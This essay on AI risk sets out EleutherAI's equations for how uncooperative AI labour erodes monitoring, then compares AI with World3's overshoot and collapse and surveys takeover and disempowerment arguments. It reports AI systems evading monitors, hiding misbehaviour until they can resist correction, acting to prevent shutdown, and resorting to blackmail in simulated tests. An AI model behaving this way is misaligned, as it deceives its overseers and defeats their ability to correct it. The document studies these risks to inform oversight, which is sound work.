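EleutherAI's model puts an erosion loop for AI into equations. David Johnston, its main author, had help from AI systems with the mathematics. The model divides the AI labour that builds new AI systems into two pools. Cooperative labour improves oversight and tends to produce cooperative successors. Uncooperative labour makes its successors harder to oversee and correct, and tends to produce more uncooperative labour. Labour is sorted by task, so an AI system that misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks contributes to both pools.

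People and cooperative AI also create some uncooperative AI by mistake, for example through careless training. EleutherAI calls this leakage. It runs in one direction only, because mistakes are unlikely to make an uncooperative system cooperative.

Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, h the amount of human labour per unit of AI labour, and x the share of misbehaviour that developers have found and fixed. With leakage at the same rate, k, for people and AI, the uncooperative labour produced before any correction is

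P = k(1 − u + h) + ru

where r is how well uncooperative AI reproduces itself compared with cooperative AI. The uncooperative share then changes at the rate

du/dσ = 1.75[(1 − x)P/F − u]

F is the total new labour, including human work:

F = 1 − u + h + ru − 0.7xP

The 0.7 is the share of caught labour that is lost, for example when a filter blocks an answer. Retraining turns the rest into cooperative labour. The 1.75 reflects how quickly new AI systems replace old ones.

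The model measures progress in σ, the natural logarithm of the factor by which AI labour has grown, rather than in time. One unit of σ is about 1.44 doublings. Faster AI progress therefore moves the world along the same path in less time, as long as monitoring and fixing speed up with it. Human labour stays fixed, so h halves whenever AI labour doubles.

Three stocks determine x. Problems that developers have found but not fixed are b, problems they have fixed are s, and e represents the ways in which misbehaviour can escape notice. Each is relative to the amount of AI labour:

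db/dσ = M/F − ρb − b

ds/dσ = ρb − s

de/dσ = E/F − e

x = s/(b + s + e)

M is new monitoring and ρ is the rate at which developers fix known problems. The last term in each of the first three equations is dilution, since old monitoring covers less of a growing pool of AI. If people and AI are equally good at monitoring, then

M = c(1 − u + h)

E = c₀F + acu

New automation creates blind spots at a rate c₀ even if no system tries to hide anything. Uncooperative AI adds deliberate evasion, with an advantage a over monitoring that includes any extra effort it makes. Together, these two equations form the erosion loop. As u rises, more labour goes into evasion and less into monitoring, so developers fix a smaller share of misbehaviour and more uncooperative labour survives.

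### Where the numbers come from

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share now | 5% | Observed misbehaviour of 2.5 percent, half of the assumed total |
| Human labour per unit of AI labour, h | 5 | An estimate that AI speeds up developers by 20 percent |
| Leakage, k | 0.062 | The value that keeps today's uncooperative share steady |
| Self-reproduction, r | 1 | No clear reason to favour either pool |
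| Evasion advantage, a | 2 | Uncooperative AI probably tries harder |
| Fix rate, ρ | 1.27 | Known misbehaviour halves in about four months, AI labour doubles in about five |

The 2.5 percent comes from two kinds of test. OpenAI's monitors found deception in about 4.8 percent of real use for o3 and 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2 thinking. In Google DeepMind's simulated coding and research tasks, Gemini models committed sabotage in 2 to 3 percent of runs, but in well under 1 percent when the tasks were more realistic. The assumption that monitors detect half of all misbehaviour has much weaker support, and EleutherAI considers anything from 30 to 90 percent plausible.

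The constants c and c₀ are both about 1, so monitoring covers half of misbehaviour in the long run as long as the uncooperative pool stays small. EleutherAI chose these values by assuming that monitoring and blind spots are already in balance, and says it has no direct evidence that they are.

### A plateau at about 25 percent

With these values, the uncooperative share rises from 5 percent and levels off at about 25 percent. At EleutherAI's estimated growth rate, AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year. About 1.4 years later, the uncooperative share passes 10 percent, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. It reaches 20 percent more than five years after AI labour overtakes human labour.

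In the equations, the uncooperative share of AI labour levels off at 25 percent. Human labour is negligible by then, and out of every 100 units of AI labour, 75 are cooperative and 25 are not. The cooperative units leak about 5 units of new uncooperative labour and the other 25 reproduce themselves, which makes about 30. Developers catch and fix about 19 percent of this, leaving 24. Total new labour is about 96 units after the losses from filtering, so the uncooperative share is again 25 percent.

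Monitoring erodes from covering 50 percent of misbehaviour to about 34 percent at the plateau. If coverage had stayed at 50 percent, the same equations would give a plateau of about 16 percent, so erosion accounts for a little under half of the rise. The rest comes mainly from the shrinking human share of the work of building AI. People now do most of that work, which limits the ability of uncooperative systems to reproduce themselves, but this limit weakens as automation grows.

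The central path therefore has erosion but no runaway collapse. According to the equations, even a share of 40 percent would drift back towards 25 percent once monitoring had adjusted. This result is sensitive to the fix rate, though, and EleutherAI finds that a rate somewhat below the central value leads to a complete takeover by the uncooperative pool.

EleutherAI also drew seven of the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. In about 35 percent of these runs, the uncooperative share ended below 10 percent. The ranges are largely guesses, and most values within them are assumed to be equally likely, so this figure is not the probability of success in the real world. When leakage and self-reproduction also varied over time, only 20 to 29 percent of runs ended well. Even a brief spell of bad conditions can let the uncooperative pool grow too large to bring back under control, while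 short good spells help little.

Several single changes keep the central path under 10 percent:

| Change | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| About three times as much monitoring | Below 10% |
| About six times the fix rate | Below 10% |
| Half the leakage from AI labour | Below 10% |
| Uncooperative AI reproduces 30 percent less well | Just below 10% |

Improving monitoring helps more than raising the fix rate because developers can fix only what they have found. Even an extremely high fix rate leaves the share at about 8 percent. Starting with less misbehaviour doesn't help in the long run, because the central path still ends at the same plateau.

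Leakage matters most if it is very high. EleutherAI used a rate of 0.9 to represent *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an advanced AI system becomes almost entirely uncooperative. At that rate, improving both monitoring and fixing thirtyfold leaves the uncooperative share at just over 10 percent.

### How far to trust it

The assumption most likely to make the model too pessimistic is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become more true. An AI that lies to a user about a failed test has misbehaved, but it hasn't necessarily made its successor more likely to lie. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads to successors, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5 percent. The 25 percent plateau therefore depends on a prediction about future AI behaviour as well as on today's data.

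Other simplifications could make the model too optimistic. It holds leakage constant, although more capable systems with more ambitious goals might conflict with oversight more often. It assumes that all uncooperative labour reproduces equally well, whereas the kinds that spread best would gradually make up more of the pool. It also assumes that developers never mistake cooperative work for misbehaviour, so it understates the drawbacks of tighter control.

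The misbehaviour that developers observe gives them some warning of whether they are heading for a good or bad outcome. When AI labour equals human labour, 60 percent of sampled runs end well if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today, compared with 29 percent if it is higher. When AI labour is five times human labour, the figures are 79 and 22 percent. Developers can also usually see a sudden jump in uncooperative labour at first, because the new systems need time to develop ways of hiding. But every good run has a bad counterpart whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely.

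EleutherAI trusts the model least when the uncooperative share is large. A large uncooperative pool might sabotage the cooperative one directly, and the cooperative pool might run out of capacity to suppress it. Developers might also become alarmed and move resources from expanding AI to making it safer. The equations include none of these possibilities, so they can't show whether a plateau at 25 percent would last.

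## Collapse: what would fall, and where the comparison with World3 breaks down

In EleutherAI's model, AI labour keeps growing on every path, even those where uncooperative systems take over completely. World3 has no such run, because when its soil fails or its minerals run short, the population and industry that used them up also fall. The table compares the parts of World3 with their nearest counterparts for AI.

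| In World3 | Counterpart for AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Growing stock: population and industrial capital | AI capability | Well, though capability has no natural unit |
| Limit: carrying capacity | Safety boundary | Partly, because crossing it doesn't slow growth |
| Delay: a late or mistaken response | Time to notice a danger, decide what to do and build safeguards | Well |
| Erosion: ruined soil, pollution that nature can't absorb | Weaker monitoring, lost skills, lower safety standards | Partly, because the mechanisms are plausible but there is little evidence |
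| Collapse: population and industry fall | Human control or welfare falls | Poorly, because capability may keep rising |
| Recovery: the land regains its fertility once the pressure eases | People rebuild their control | Poorly, because the pressure may never ease |

The comparison works best for the rise and worst for everything that happens after the limit.

### What grows is not what falls

Breierova introduces overshoot and collapse with the story of Goldfield, a mining town in Arizona. Miners struck gold there in 1892, and for five years about 4,000 people lived in the district, with three saloons, a brewery and a school. Then the ore quality dropped, the miners left to look for gold elsewhere, and Goldfield became a ghost town. The population fell because it had depended on gold that its own mining was using up.

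AI capability doesn't depend on human control in this way. In the earlier example of a late pause, which uses invented numbers, if nobody pauses, control capacity reaches zero about three years after capability overtakes it. By then capability is 52 times its starting level and still doubling every year, because the equation for capability growth doesn't include control.

An AI collapse would therefore be a fall in human control, and perhaps in human welfare too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people would stay prosperous but lose their influence over the economy. In the absolute form, they would struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

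Labour now earns about 60 percent of US GDP. Suppose AI cuts that share to 6 percent. If the economy grows tenfold in the meantime, total wages stay the same, but workers have much less influence over what the economy produces. If it grows only fivefold, total wages halve. GDP would look excellent in both cases, and wages could also be misleading. In one illustrative path from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

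A collapse of this kind wouldn't stop itself. When most of a deer herd has died, the vegetation can grow back, but if AI capability stays high after control has failed, the pressure on control stays high too. There wouldn't be any oscillation either, because that would require capability to fall, which would happen only if people deliberately withdrew AI systems.

Recovery might be impossible, because people would need control over AI systems to reduce what those systems can do. Ozone depletion was different because it didn't weaken the governments that banned CFCs.

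Kulveit and colleagues argue that even brutal systems have so far eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because economies and states needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need is weaker in states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI took over most human roles, a state could fail its people and still grow richer. AI would then have removed the dependence that makes industry fall in World3.

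### When dependence would act as a brake

But AI still needs people. AI Impacts, a research project, points out that an AI system that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity. This protection would end with what Cotra calls a self-sufficient AI population, one that could maintain its power supply, mine raw materials, make new chips and keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities this would take.

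Until then, a disaster that ruined the human economy could bring AI down with it, as in World3. Whether it did would depend on how much of the work people still do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new chips add 60 percent a year to AI's computing power and worn-out chips remove 20 percent. Let s be the share of chip production that needs people, and d the share of their work that the disaster stops. Computing power then grows at a rate of

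0.6(1 − sd) − 0.2

and shrinks only if sd is more than two-thirds.

| Share of chip production that needs people | Human work that must stop before computing power shrinks |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 67% |
| 80% | More than 83% |
| 67% or less | Computing power never shrinks |

The formula assumes that losing a tenth of the work reduces output by a tenth. But if a factory stops when one repair crew is missing, even a small human share of the work can act as a brake.

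In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how long AI will depend on human labor. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robotics, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Six years ago he reported on sidewalk delivery robots that already worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He also doubts that AI systems could quickly acquire the unwritten knowledge of people who run chip factories. Even if robots could do 99 percent of a job at a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do the rest, and he thinks such jobs would require far more than the few thousand people Cotra has in mind.

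Cotra replies that robots lack good brains more than good bodies, and that chip companies have strong reasons to train AI on the tasks that slow production. She also thinks superintelligent systems might skip humanoid robots and invent something like microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee's examples are good evidence that automating physical work is slow when people do the engineering, but weaker evidence about how slow it would be if AI systems did most of the engineering.

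Even if Lee is right, AI's dependence on people does more to protect their lives than their control. AI can need people's work without needing their consent. An engineer who keeps a power station running supports the AI systems it supplies, whether or not she has any say in what they do. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Lee thinks a society in which an AI model made all the important decisions, and people with cameras and earpieces carried them out, would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace those people. He doubts that they would put up with it.

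A loss of control would therefore slow AI down only if people responded by withdrawing work that AI needs, such as running power plants or making chips. They could do this only while they were able to organise and nobody could replace or coerce them.

The brake could also act late. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes how the loop in which AI helps to build better AI can run through software alone, so capability could keep rising on existing chips for a while after chip production stopped. An AI system that planned ahead might also keep people alive and working until it no longer needed them, so its dependence on them would only postpone the danger.

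### Strategy, aggregation and rivalry

Unlike soil that has lost its fertility through overuse, an AI system might hide its failure from the people who rely on it. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) discusses simulated scenarios in which AI models faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. Many leading models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, sometimes after acknowledging that it was unethical. Sornette and colleagues attribute this to learning from human writing, which is full of threats and unequal bargains, rather than to malice. They argue that models reproduce those strategies in situations where people have often used them. The scenarios were artificial, so they show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

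A modeller can fit some strategic behaviour into the overshoot pattern by treating concealment as a longer delay and sabotage of safeguards as faster erosion. EleutherAI did something similar by giving uncooperative AI an advantage in evading monitors. But this works only if concealment changes gradually. If a system behaves well in every test until it is strong enough to resist correction, the visible signs stay the same however close the danger is, and a fixed delay cannot represent that.

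Capability and control also each combine many quantities. World3 has the same weakness, since it treats all long-lived pollutants as one. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, explain how a smooth total can hide abrupt changes. A model's average prediction error falls along a regular curve as developers use more data and computing power, but its specific abilities are hard to predict and sometimes appear suddenly. For example, OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics benchmark on which earlier models had solved 2 percent. If a dangerous ability appeared that suddenly, people watching an overall index might get no warning.

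One remedy is to apply the pattern to each kind of failure separately, as Sienicki and Sienicki recommend for safeguards. This makes the argument easier to test, but it can miss causes that several dangers share. Suppose each of ten safeguards has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one fails, but almost no chance that all ten do. If all ten rely on the same flawed AI model, there is a 5 percent chance that they all fail together.

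Kolt and colleagues give two reasons to expect such correlations. Companies build many products on a few underlying models, and models that misbehave in one way, such as by writing insecure code, tend to misbehave in unrelated ways too. Treating control as a single quantity is therefore less crude than it looks, at least where many safeguards share a weakness.

World3 also has a single world population, whereas many companies and states develop AI. For a danger that would spread worldwide, a model can still track a single developer, whichever is furthest ahead, but the presence of rivals changes what a pause achieves. If the leader would reach the safety boundary in month 12 and its closest rival in month 15, a complete halt by the leader delays the crossing by only three months.

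For slower harms, the differences between countries matter more. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different institutions. The European Union's social protections, for example, might let it absorb job losses that would cause unrest elsewhere. A country that kept its own expertise could also help others recover, much as people could restock an empty island with reindeer from another herd. But Kulveit and colleagues expect states that keep relying on people to fall behind those that hand more over to AI. The protection these differences offer therefore depends on whether countries that adopt AI more slowly can stay independent.

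### Which catastrophe arguments fit

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides catastrophe arguments into two kinds. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's analysis of both draws on work by Jay Forrester and Donella Meadows, but the accumulative kind is much closer to overshoot and collapse.

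| Argument | Does it need a late response? | Does it need erosion? | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Eroding oversight | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Accumulating social harms | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Sudden takeover by a deceptive system | It helps, but isn't essential | No | Poor |
| Deliberate misuse | Sometimes | No | Poor |

In Kasirzadeh's example of accumulating harms, set in 2040, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem weakens the institutions that would have to deal with the others. A final shock then triggers collapse, as some biologists think the storms of winter 1963–64 did on St. Matthew Island, where the reindeer had already eaten most of their winter food.

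Gradual disempowerment has a clearer erosion loop than most arguments about AI, and each step in the loop might make sense to the person taking it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. Human ability then declines before the automation arrives, which makes the automation more necessary. Companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and so become richer still.

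Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only reinforcing loops and leave out human resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have more recently gone on strike over AI. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development before it arrives, which he calls a social singularity. Such a reaction would be a balancing loop and could provide the check that the AI case otherwise lacks.

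Jedlička overstates how passive the people in these scenarios are. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest and expect AI-equipped police to suppress it. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He is right that a model without backlash is incomplete. But backlash is most powerful while states and companies still need the protesters, so it could also come too late.

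Eroding oversight fits for the same reasons, although in EleutherAI's central case the erosion ends in a plateau rather than a collapse.

The case for a sudden takeover rests on other premises. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay that matches risks from superintelligence with historical examples, argues that a system that plans and persuades better than people could outmanoeuvre them, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from shutting it down. One of its examples is Francisco Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions. The Incas, weakened by civil war and disease, fell to an opponent with better coordination and weapons, not because they had overshot anything. Fast growth and slow correction could explain why nobody stopped a dangerous AI system earlier, but the takeover itself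 depends on the system's goals and power.

Deliberate misuse can happen even if an AI system does exactly what its user asks. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that researchers should compare people with AI assistance to similar people with only ordinary tools, because the danger comes from the difference between the two groups. That difference could be large enough to allow a terrible attack even if AI stopped improving and no safeguard weakened. Overshoot is relevant only when new abilities reach attackers faster than defenders can adapt.

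### Three possible endpoints

An argument that people will lose control of AI is incomplete without an account of what then happens to those people. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three endpoints, and an overshoot argument needs a further step to reach any of them.

| Endpoint | Definition | What the argument must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No living members of *Homo sapiens* remain | Why even scattered groups that depend little on modern infrastructure would die |
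| Irreversible civilisational collapse | Humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, though people may survive | Why the survivors could never rebuild |
| Permanent human disempowerment | Humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it, even if people are prosperous | Why people could never take back the decisions they had handed over |

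Overshoot fits permanent disempowerment best, because control is what erodes. But it supports only the claim that people would lose control, not that the loss would be permanent. People often delegate decisions and later change their minds. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Northern cod stayed scarce for decades after the fishing ban before their numbers rose strongly.

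Extinction is the hardest endpoint to reach. A breakdown that destroyed the world economy would leave many people alive. It would also damage the power plants and factories that AI relies on, unless AI had become self-sufficient by then.

The three endpoints also affect how to add up the risk. Let D be a disaster on the scale of a whole civilisation, E the event that humanity reaches at least one endpoint, and Q the chance of avoiding all three after such a disaster. Then

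P(E) = P(D)(1 − Q) + P(E without D)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster is 10 percent and the chance of avoiding every endpoint afterwards is 90 percent. The first term is then 1 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance of permanent disempowerment without any disaster, the total is 3 percent, and someone who considered only disasters would miss two-thirds of it. Preparing for recovery can reduce the first term but does much less for the second, because people don't mount an emergency response when a committee gradually stops overruling its software.

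### Harm without malice, and rates instead of levels

Despite these mismatches, the overshoot pattern has an advantage over stories about hostile machines because it needs no villain. Fishing crews didn't want to destroy the cod. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues describe humans losing influence through ordinary incentives, without AI systems planning it or seizing power. Sornette and colleagues think the main danger from human-level AI is that it amplifies human power and conflict. Inconsistent laws and values have survived partly because events moved slowly enough for people to fix problems, and AI could leave too little time for that. Dismissing the idea of a malevolent computer as absurd doesn't answer these arguments, and neither would a developer's proof that its models had no bad intentions.

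The pattern also compares how fast AI capability grows with how fast people can respond, whereas much of the debate is about the level of capability. For example, the silly mistakes that current AI systems still make show only how capable they are today. Those mistakes would be reassuring if capability were growing slowly or people could respond quickly, but they don't show that either is true.

Rates also matter for the timing of policy. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with a pandemic, in which lockdowns and border closures work best early, when governments know least. If infections double every three days, a government that waits fifteen days for better data faces an outbreak 32 times as large. Kolt and colleagues conclude that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time even as the evidence improves, so they want regulators to have the staff and powers to act early.
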